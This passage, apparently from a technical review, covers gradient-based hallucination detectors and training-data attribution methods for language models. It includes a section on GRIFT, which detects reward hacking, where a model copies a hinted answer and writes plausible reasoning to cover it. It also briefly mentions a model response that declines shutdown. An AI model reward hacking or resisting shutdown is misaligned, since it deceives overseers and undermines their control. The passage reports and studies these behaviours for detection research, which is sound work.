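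Zhang, Zhang and Zheng also tested AURORA on mathematical reasoning and on descriptions of images, with two models that process both text and images. Its accuracy on mathematics was 79.3% with Llama 3.2 11B and 76.6% with Qwen3.5 9B. On image descriptions, with features from all of Qwen's layers, it reached 70.4% for false spatial relations, about 79% for false objects and attributes, and 98.5% for invented events. The researchers describe these tests as out-of-domain but do not state which data they used to train the classifier, so it is unclear how far it had to generalise.

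### Who wrote the false answers

The labels in Grad Detect come from the replies of the model under test, so the errors are the model's own. This is not true of AURORA or EGH on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background text, and told it to write a plausible but false answer. ChatGPT did this for two styles of prompt and then picked the more convincing result. For a question about a politician's party, for instance, the right answer was "Conservative" and the invented one was "Labour Party".

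The invented answers are also much longer than the true ones. The instructions limited them to about five more words than the right answer, but *Chainpoll* (2023) reports average lengths of 66 characters for the false answers and 14 for the true ones. About 90% of the true answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 92.5% without using a language model, which makes AURORA's 96% to 98% on this dataset less impressive. The length of an answer affects its gradient, so the classifier may have learned a similar rule.

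Length can be a clue to natural errors too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a Mistral model's incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones, and that detectors based on length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated ones. A gradient classifier should therefore have to beat one that uses only answer length, but Zhang, Zhang and Zheng do not include this baseline.

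The researchers do not explain where the false answers for the other three datasets came from. HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD supply questions with correct answers, so a person or a model must have written the incorrect ones. When the researchers compared model sizes, they tested every model on the same held-out set, which suggests that the models were not judging their own replies.

The Llama classifier trained on HotpotQA scored 96.7% on TriviaQA but only 56.3%, close to chance, on HaluEval, even though HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA. The other three models showed the same pattern less strongly. AURORA's performance may therefore depend more on how the false answers were produced than on the subject of the questions.

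A probe that Zhang, Zhang and Zheng used for comparison also did far better in their tests than in its original ones. The probe, from *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is a small classifier trained on how the hidden states change from layer to layer. With Llama-3-8B, its original AUROC was 0.76 on HaluEval and 0.73 on TriviaQA. In the AURORA experiments, the same probe on the same model had accuracies of 96% and 94%. An AUROC of 0.76 is far too low for a balanced accuracy of 96%, so the conditions must have differed greatly, and AURORA's test was probably much easier.

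A model's own errors are likely to be harder to detect than errors in someone else's text. When a model reads a false answer by ChatGPT, it may assign the text a low probability, which makes the loss and gradient large. Its own confident errors have a small loss, as do its confident correct answers. AURORA could still find differences in gradient direction, but its published accuracies do not show that it can. Running AURORA on replies from the model under test, with correct and incorrect replies matched for length and probability, would settle this. It would also allow a fair comparison with Grad Detect, which neither paper attempts.

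### Gradients of a model's own reasoning

The GRIFT detector comes closer to that experiment, although it looks for a different kind of misbehaviour. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward without solving the task. In the paper's mathematics problems, for example, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, so a model could copy it and write plausible reasoning to go with it.

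GRIFT computes the loss on the model's own reasoning. It takes the gradient for LoRA adapters in the five layers where the hidden states change most, compresses it by random projection and divides it by its norm, leaving only its direction. A clustering algorithm then sorts these gradients into two groups without labels. To identify the group containing hacks, a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects the 16 examples nearest the centre of each group. GRIFT needs far fewer labels than Grad Detect or AURORA, but only because hacks and non-hacks already form separate clusters.

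GRIFT had an F1 score of about 80% on logic and programming tasks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. TRACE, which checks whether a model can already give the answer when its reasoning is cut short, scored about 60%. A language model that looked for hacks in the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. GRIFT became less accurate once hacks made up more than 90% of the examples, because its clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size.

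Wang and colleagues also found that neither text length nor gradient norm clearly separated the hacking responses from the non-hacking ones. This supports the idea behind Grad Detect that a gradient's direction can carry information that its norm does not.

GRIFT's success may still be partly due to differences in problem difficulty. In mathematics and programming, Wang and colleagues counted a response as hacking if the model was right when the hint was correct and wrong when the hint was false, and as genuine if the model was right in both cases. The hacks therefore come mostly from problems that the model could not solve by itself, and the genuine solutions from problems that it could. A gradient that reflected only difficulty would separate many of them. Comparing hacked and genuine solutions to the same problem could rule this out.

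## Tracing an answer back to training examples

Grad Detect compares a question's gradient with the gradients of questions whose outcomes are already known. Training data attribution instead compares it with the gradients of training examples, to find which examples made the model's answer more likely. If the answer is false, the most influential examples might show where the error came from.

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on an answer would be to delete the example, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. This leave-one-out retraining requires a separate training run for every example. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate that change using a single trained model.

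### The influence function

Let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss J over N training examples. Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*),

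where H is the Hessian of J. The extra weight moves θ in a direction that lowers the loss on z, and H⁻¹ makes the movement larger where the training data constrain the weights less.

Now let q be a question together with the model's answer. By the chain rule, the loss on q falls at the rate

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that z made the answer more likely. Adding another copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, so it lowers the loss on q by about I/N. Deleting z raises the loss by about the same amount. Some papers define the influence with the opposite sign.

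TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no Hessian. A training step on z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), and therefore changes the loss on q by about −η∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints θₖ saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ).

It gives credit to examples for steps in the training run that took place, whereas an influence function concerns a run that ended differently.

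A small example shows what the Hessian adds. Suppose a model has two weights, the test gradient is (1, 2), and two training examples have gradients A = (2, 1) and B = (−1, 0.5). The plain dot products are 4 for A and 0 for B. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing each weight's term by its curvature gives 2/4 + 2 = 2.5 for A and −1/4 + 1 = 0.75 for B. A training step on B hurts the answer through the first weight and helps it through the second, and in the plain product these effects cancel. But the loss on the other training examples curves more sharply along the first weight, so that weight would move less and most of the harm would not occur, which means B counts in favour of the answer.

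### Approximations for large models

For a large model, H is too big to store, let alone invert. Older methods approximate H⁻¹∇L(q) iteratively, starting again for every query and often taking thousands of steps, each at least as long as a gradient computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced these steps with EK-FAC, an approximation fit once per model.

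EK-FAC starts from the same layer-by-layer approximation as Laplace-LoRA. Each layer has one covariance matrix, A, for its input activations and another, S, for the derivatives with respect to its outputs. This assumes that layers are independent and that activations are independent of derivatives. If V is a gradient arranged as a matrix, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

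The steps so far are standard K-FAC. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the eigenvectors of A and S, which together define a million directions for this layer, but measures how much the gradients vary along each direction instead of inferring it from A and S. It then adds a damping term λ to every value so that none is too close to zero to divide by.

TRAK shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which has far fewer rows than the model has weights. Products between the shortened gradients are close to the original products on average. TRAK also estimates the curvature matrix from the shortened training gradients, which makes the matrix small enough to invert. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which builds on the same idea. TrackStar divides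 each gradient entry by its typical size, which the optimizer estimated during training, then projects the gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales the result to length one.

Another shortcut replaces training gradients with forward passes over the training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes one copy of the model more likely to give the answer and another copy less likely, then compares the loss of each training example under the two copies. With a single small step of size η in each direction, the difference is about 2η∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z), which is the plain gradient product again, scaled by 2η.

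### Do the estimates match retraining?

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017 and showed that the estimates worked for a convolutional network with only 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. They picked the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. They removed each of the 40 in turn, continued training from the existing weights for 6% of the original number of steps, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with and without weight decay.

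| Network | MNIST, with decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally less accurate for deeper networks. Weight decay improved them for every network on MNIST but worsened them for two of the four on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also varied by test image, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network alone. Basu and colleagues could compute the Hessian exactly for a tiny network, and the correlation there was 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without it, so approximating the Hessian was not the main problem.

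For an ImageNet network, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) attributed most of the mismatch to three differences between retraining and what the formula describes. Retraining starts from fresh weights, whereas the formula describes a change from the current ones. The formula also includes damping, which keeps the weights near their current values, and retraining does not. Finally, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes their predictions even if no example is removed. The straight-line approximation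 and the approximate inverse contributed far less.

They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To find the effect of removing an example, it raises the loss on that example while penalising both changes to the network's predictions on the training data and movement away from the current weights. The table gives Spearman correlations on MNIST between influence estimates and three kinds of ground truth, after removing randomly chosen training images.

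| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity and aren't fragile. The claim of accuracy is a little too strong for LeNet, and each network had only 20 removals. Still, the contrast between the columns is clear. It also explains why the small network did so well in the earlier tests, since Basu and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps to reach a minimum and looked only at the most influential images.

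Someone tracing an error can use the PBRF to identify which examples the current model would need to "unlearn" for the answer to become less likely, with everything else held as constant as possible. This doesn't establish what the model would have answered if it had never seen those examples. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

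### Self-influence and the Laplace variance

An influence function can also compare an example with itself. The self-influence of z is

I(z, z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This has the same form as the Laplace variance. The Laplace approximation takes the covariance of the weights to be the inverse of the total curvature, which is H⁻¹/N because H is an average over N examples. By the delta method, the variance of the loss on z across plausible weight settings is then

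Var[L(z)] ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The right-hand side also estimates how much the loss on z would have risen if training had left z out. So if the loss on an example is uncertain, training on that example would have changed the model's prediction for it. Multiplying the variance of the loss by p² gives the variance of the answer's probability, p.

Applying the same argument to two different examples gives Cov[L(q), L(z)] ≈ I(z, q)/N. A training example therefore has a large influence on an answer if the weight settings that fit the example well also tend to make the answer likely.

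In the two-weight example, the test input's self-influence is 1/4 + 4 = 4.25. Without the curvature it would be 5, the squared gradient norm that Grünefeld and colleagues use under their isotropy assumption, apart from the factor p². The training examples have self-influences of 2 for A and 0.5 for B. Dividing each example's influence by the square root of the product of its self-influence and the test input's gives a correlation, 0.86 for A and 0.51 for B. TrackStar does this when it scales its corrected gradients to length one. B is much closer to A on this scale than in raw influence, where A has 2.5 and B has 0.75.

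#### Memorised, mislabelled and unfamiliar examples

High self-influence is a sign of memorisation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes Feldman's standard memorisation score, which is the probability a model assigns to an example's label when the example is in the training set minus the probability when it is not. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) estimates this score using self-influence, which avoids retraining the model without the example.

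The curvature helps here because, as Merullo and colleagues pointed out, directions in weight space that serve only one memorised passage have low average curvature, so their inverse curvature is large. In the earlier illustration, the average curvature was 0.1 for a memorised direction and 5 for a shared one. If the squared gradients were equal, the memorised direction would contribute 50 times as much to self-influence as the shared one.

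Mislabelled examples also tend to score high. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this is because, when an example is the only one of its kind, only training on that example reduces its loss. Training on other photographs of cats or dogs doesn't help the model fit a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". The same is true of a correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed, so a person still has to check the highest-scoring examples.

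Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a new input would fall if that input were added to the training set with the chosen target as its label. Lee and AlRegib use gradients to detect unfamiliar images for a similar reason, but in self-influence, curvature determines how much each weight counts.

Self-influence can identify mislabelled training examples, but it does not reliably identify false answers. The label on a mislabelled example comes from outside the model and conflicts with what the model learned from other examples. At inference, the only available label is usually the model's own answer, which creates no such conflict. Self-influence, like the gradient norm, is therefore usually small for a confident answer, whether or not the answer is true.

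### Influential text in large language models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They could not check the estimates against retraining, so they compared them with the PBRF instead. On the smallest model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the much slower iterative method did, and better than plain gradient products did. For most queries, they then scanned at least 10 million passages of pretraining text.

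No query traced back to a single training passage. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole response by e (about 2.7). None of the eight plotted queries had a passage above 1, and values above 0.1 (an 11% increase) were rare. Influence was still uneven. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

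The kind of training text that most influenced a response changed with model size. In one response, an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were about bishops and coalition politics. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay.

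Word order mattered more than Grosse and colleagues expected. A passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. Text that names George Washington and then calls him the first president would have little influence on the answer to a prompt that asks for the first president's name. A model could therefore get the question wrong even if the fact appeared many times in its training data.

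Grosse and colleagues treated all weights outside the feed-forward layers as fixed, so their results leave out any effect of training examples on those weights. They also studied only pretraining, so the influences don't measure what later fine-tuning contributed to an answer.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Factual questions offer a clearer test, because people can agree on which passages state a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, 2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences with one entity blanked out. They selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, then tested whether attribution could find the sentences that state each fact. The candidates were all of those sentences plus up to 300 distractors per fact.

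They compared TracIn with BM25, a classic search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They scored both methods by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. An MRR of 1.0 means that a correct sentence always comes first.

BM25 scored 0.776. TracIn scored 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model had learned the facts. A method that located when the model learned the facts should score higher with the fine-tuning checkpoints. TracIn worked best with gradients from the embedding layer alone. These gradients still carry information about context because the backward pass goes through the rest of the model before reaching that layer.

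Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to saturation. Once a model has nearly learned a fact, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, leaving little to trace. To avoid this, they invented facts about entities such as "entity-3300" and varied the wording and the numerals. TracIn then ranked a correct sentence first every time, while BM25 scored 0.877. Word matching can also do poorly on real text. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply when the queries were paraphrased, but also that TracIn failed to find supporting examples whose questions had a different form.

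#### A whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) in an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages and used a separate language model to judge whether the passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

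| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| The same, without scaling to length one | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

TrackStar was much better than text search at finding passages that change the model's answer, but much worse at finding passages that state the fact. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the fact's probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.52% for sentences automatically labeled as stating the fact.

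The probability test favours gradient methods by design, because one training step on a passage changes the answer's loss by roughly the gradient product, which these methods compute. The test also measures how a passage would change the finished model. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have almost no effect by then, because of saturation.

The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on scaling. Without it, long passages with large gradients rank highest for almost any question. TRAK, which lacks this step, scored an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Results from small candidate sets, including those of Akyürek and colleagues, therefore poorly predict performance on real corpora.

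Many of the influential passages seemed to support a general expectation. For a question about where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast announcement for a question about Cadillac.

#### A test with controlled retraining

Such passages might be errors of the method or might really have shaped the answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by training pairs of small GPT-2-style models, one on the full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that express certain facts or grammatical patterns. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed material.

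The share was as high as 86% for one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, it was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. Even these figures required knowing the right answer, because they come from a ranking by the difference in influence between the right and the wrong answer.

Among the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The method may not be the only reason so few mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four points, so the models must have learned many of them from indirect evidence or guessed them from associations.

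Sindlinger and colleagues also compared ways to handle curvature. K-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and replacing the curvature with the identity matrix was the worst throughout. Evidence on the isotropy assumption is therefore mixed. Grünefeld and colleagues cite two studies of large language models in which damping made the inverse curvature almost proportional to the identity, so correcting for curvature changed nothing. The correction did help in the far smaller models of Sindlinger and colleagues, and in the 810-million-parameter model of Grosse and colleagues.

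BM25 beat or matched the gradient methods on two of the four grammatical patterns and did worse on the other two. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews several benchmarks and notes that BM25's results elsewhere are just as mixed.

### Finding errors or explaining them

The most direct evidence on wrong answers comes from Chang and colleagues, who studied 1,592 answers from their model that were marked wrong. They used each answer as the target and looked at the ten passages that influenced it most. For 28.5% of the answers, at least one of these passages contained the same claim. Many of those answers were right even though they didn't match the answer key. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the key listed "comedian". It also placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the key listed Australia, but both countries have a Victoria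 Park.

Most of the other influential passages only partly matched the question. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model output "English", and one of the top passages repeated that an entry "is only available in English". Such errors come from learned associations rather than from a false statement in the training data that someone could delete. This fits the finding of Sindlinger and colleagues that some influential sentences contain a phrase such as "capital of" but neither of the entities in question.

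BM25 cannot provide this kind of explanation because, as *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out, its scores contain no information about the model. Given the same query, it would return the same passages for a model that answers "English" and one that answers "French".

Attribution could reveal that an answer is wrong only through the pattern of influences across training examples, not through their total. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero, so their influences on an answer also add up to zero, whether the answer is true or false.

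One such pattern would be the presence of a training passage that states the answer. In Chang and colleagues' test, TrackStar found one for 51.5% of the correct answers and 28.5% of the model's supposed errors. The gap suggests that this pattern might help detect errors, although the two groups of questions overlap and differ in difficulty, and Chang and colleagues did not test it as a detector. The gradient would contribute little to such a detector, because a separate language model checks the passages and BM25 finds supporting passages far more often than TrackStar does. A false answer would also pass the check if the training text contains the same falsehood.

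Self-influence is the only quantity in this family that scores a single answer without searching the training examples. It is the same kind of uncertainty estimate as the one that performed close to chance on TriviaQA, although that one assumed isotropy instead of using the curvature.

Attribution is therefore more useful after someone has found an error. If the influential passages state the falsehood, correcting the data might help. If they state a correct answer that differs from the answer key, the key is wrong. If they match only a name or a phrase, the model probably needs more text on the subject. Even then, more than one method is worth trying, because *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution can give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the type that supports the explanation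 they prefer.

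## Whether gradients tell more than activations

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the gradient from the activations. So Kamat and colleagues cannot be literally right when they explain Grad Detect's success by saying that gradients provide information about errors that activations alone do not. The same applies to the similar explanation that Zhang, Zhang and Zheng give for AURORA. But a detector is usually a small classifier trained on a few thousand answers, and it may learn more from a gradient than from the activations behind it. Few experiments have compared the two on equal terms.

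### What follows from the chain rule

Take a network in which layer k multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function φ, so that zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ and aₖ = φ(zₖ). The backward pass starts with the error at the output, δₙ = p − t, and works down through the earlier layers:

δₖ = φ′(zₖ) ⊙ (Wₖ₊₁ᵀ δₖ₊₁),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gradient for Wₖ is δₖaₖ₋₁ᵀ. The forward pass supplies every a, z and p in these formulas. The weights are fixed, and the target t is either a fixed label or the answer under test. The gradient is therefore a function of quantities that exist before the backward pass begins. Attention and normalisation make the formulas longer but do not change this.

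The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase it. If A stands for all the activations, G for the gradient and Y for whether the answer is correct, then I(G; Y) ≤ I(A; Y), because G is calculated from A. The random noise in EPGS does not raise this limit, because it is independent of the question. Only a target that contains outside information, such as the true answer, could add information.

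The limit applies to all the activations together, but many probes use a single vector. Liang and colleagues rank the places where one can observe a language model's uncertainty, from most to least informative. The updates from attention heads and feed-forward blocks add up to the hidden state, which determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine the probabilities of different meanings. Each step can lose information. A weight gradient depends on the inputs and outputs of individual layers, so it can contain information that is missing from the last hidden state. A probe on all layers could use the same information without a backward pass.

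### Usable information

Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. As Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, although it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a predictive family V, which is the set of classifiers available to the observer, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss within that family:

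Hᵥ(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V.

The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over classifiers that ignore X:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, a calculation such as decryption can increase the quantity. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the increase does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the calculation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

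A weight gradient is a product of activations and backpropagated errors, and a small example shows why that could help detect wrong answers. Suppose an activation a and an error δ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the model's answer is wrong whenever they have the same sign. Half the answers are wrong, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. A linear classifier given a and δ separately gets no usable information from them. The product aδ is 1 for every wrong answer and −1 for every right one, so a linear classifier given the product can extract the whole bit. A small neural network could learn to multiply a and δ itself, so the gradient would give it no advantage.

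In a deep network, δ is much harder to reconstruct than a product of two numbers, because it depends on how all the later layers respond to the current one. In a 32-layer model, the hidden states of every token at layer 10 determine everything the later layers compute, but a probe on layer 10 would have to imitate those 22 layers to use that information, after training on perhaps a few thousand answers. The backward pass uses the model's own weights to calculate how those layers affect the loss. The best theoretical argument for gradients is that they could therefore help a small detector, although the effect of later layers may be unrelated to whether an answer is true.

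### Using the weights without a backward pass

A detector can also use the model's weights to choose which activations to read. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) do this in *HARP*. Their method applies a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix W, which turns the last hidden vector h into logits. The decomposition writes W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. If σᵢ is small, the part of h along vᵢ hardly affects the logits. HARP keeps only the parts of h along the 5% or so of directions with the smallest σᵢ, on the theory that they contain traces of the model's reasoning that the output does not show. A small trained network uses these values to score each token, and the highest token score is the answer's score.

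The choice of directions made a large difference. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.840 with HARP's directions, 0.676 with random directions, and 0.629 with the same number of unprojected hidden-state values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.894, 0.595 and 0.704, in the same order.

The experiment does not show that the projection increased the usable information, because it leaves out a network that receives the whole hidden vector. Such a network could learn the same projection in its first layer, so by the formal definition it would have at least as much usable information. Any advantage of HARP over it would have to come from the limited number of training examples. That limit matters a great deal in practice. Xu and colleagues show that estimates of usable information become less reliable as the family of classifiers grows more complex, and a compact, well-chosen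 set of inputs reduces the risk of overfitting. Gradient summaries may help for the same reason.

HARP also shows how a gradient can hide useful information. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − t) = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(p − t)) vᵢ.

Each component is multiplied by σᵢ, so this gradient is smallest along the directions that HARP uses. The gradient for the weights, (p − t)hᵀ, still contains all of h. The choice of gradient can therefore make this information easier or harder for a detector to extract.

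### Image classifiers

Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) compare gradients and activations most directly in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. Like Lee and AlRegib before them, they trained a network on handwritten digits and found much larger gradients for unfamiliar images, while the loss values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped. The squared L2 norms of the activations, recorded at one convolutional layer in each block, also overlapped.

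The separation probably comes from the backpropagated errors, or from how the products of activations and errors add up across image positions, since neither the size of the activations nor the loss can explain it by itself. This fits the idea that a backward pass exposes the effect of later layers.

But the experiment compares only norms. Two activation vectors with the same norm can point in different directions, and a probe or a Mahalanobis distance would use that difference. The plots also show class averages, which should overlap less than the values for individual images. Finally, the gap in gradient norms was smaller when Lee and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet instead of digits.

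They then trained a small network to detect unfamiliar images from the list of gradient norms. It had a higher AUROC than every competitor in 17 of 24 tests. The seven tests it lost all involved ImageNet or CIFAR-100 images, and six of them used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs. For example, when a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was shown CIFAR-100 images, the gradient detector scored 0.858 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.895.

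As in the earlier work by Lee and AlRegib, the detector learned from examples of the unfamiliar images. Some of the methods it was compared with, such as the maximum probability, never use such examples. Training the same small network on the activation norms from the same layers would have been an obvious control. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from gradients and how much from the extra training.

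The tests on adversarial images were more even. Lee and colleagues trained the gradient detector and tuned the Mahalanobis detector on one kind of attack, then tested both on six others. The gradient detector did better in 16 of 24 tests, although its AUROC on one attack was only about 0.6. This is reasonable evidence that the gradient norms generalised better than one activation method.

### Weak rivals in language models

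On TriviaQA, Grad Detect had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86 across 11 models, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for a probe on the last layer's hidden states. Kamat and colleagues take this as evidence that gradients add something to activations, but the two detectors also differ in other ways. Grad Detect uses a small transformer to combine gradients from every layer, while the probe is a simple network that uses only one layer. The lighter version of Grad Detect, which scored between 0.80 and 0.85, still uses five layers.

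The probe is also surprisingly weak. In the tables of Kamat and colleagues, semantic entropy and the maximum probability both beat it on all 11 models, although their text says the probe beats all the output-based methods by 2 to 6 points. The probe's AUROC is 0.02 to 0.06 lower than that of the maximum probability, and its accuracy is 1.6 to 2.9 points lower. Yet the last hidden vector determines the maximum probability, so a well-trained probe should be able to match it if both come from the same token. The information was probably in the probe's input, but the probe did not learn to use it. Grad Detect leads this probe by 0.09 to 0.14 but leads the maximum probability by only 0.07 to 0.08.

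Liew and colleagues compared EPGS with two methods that use hidden states but need no labelled examples. EigenScore samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread, using the determinant of a covariance matrix. Effective Rank estimates how many directions the hidden states occupy. The table gives AUROCs for the questions on which a model's sampled answers closely agreed.

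| Model and questions | EPGS | EigenScore | Effective Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.578 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.586 | 0.609 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.757 | 0.757 |

On the complete datasets, EPGS led the better of the two by between 0.01 and 0.11.

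The comparison is fair in that none of these three methods learns from labelled answers. But EigenScore depends on differences between samples, and this subset contains only questions whose samples agree. Its low scores therefore reflect its design more than the information in hidden states generally. In the HARP experiments, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.691 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, while HARP's trained network reached 0.929 using the same model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues' trained probe also worked fairly well on errors that a model repeated in every sample. Hidden states evidently contain usable information about confident errors, but a detector may need labels to find it.

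EPGS also gives little support to the argument about later layers. A gradient from the middle of the network reflects the effect of many more layers than one from the last transformer block, yet the last block gave better results in 10 of 12 comparisons. With Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.774 with the last block and 0.687 with the middle one.

### AURORA against HARP

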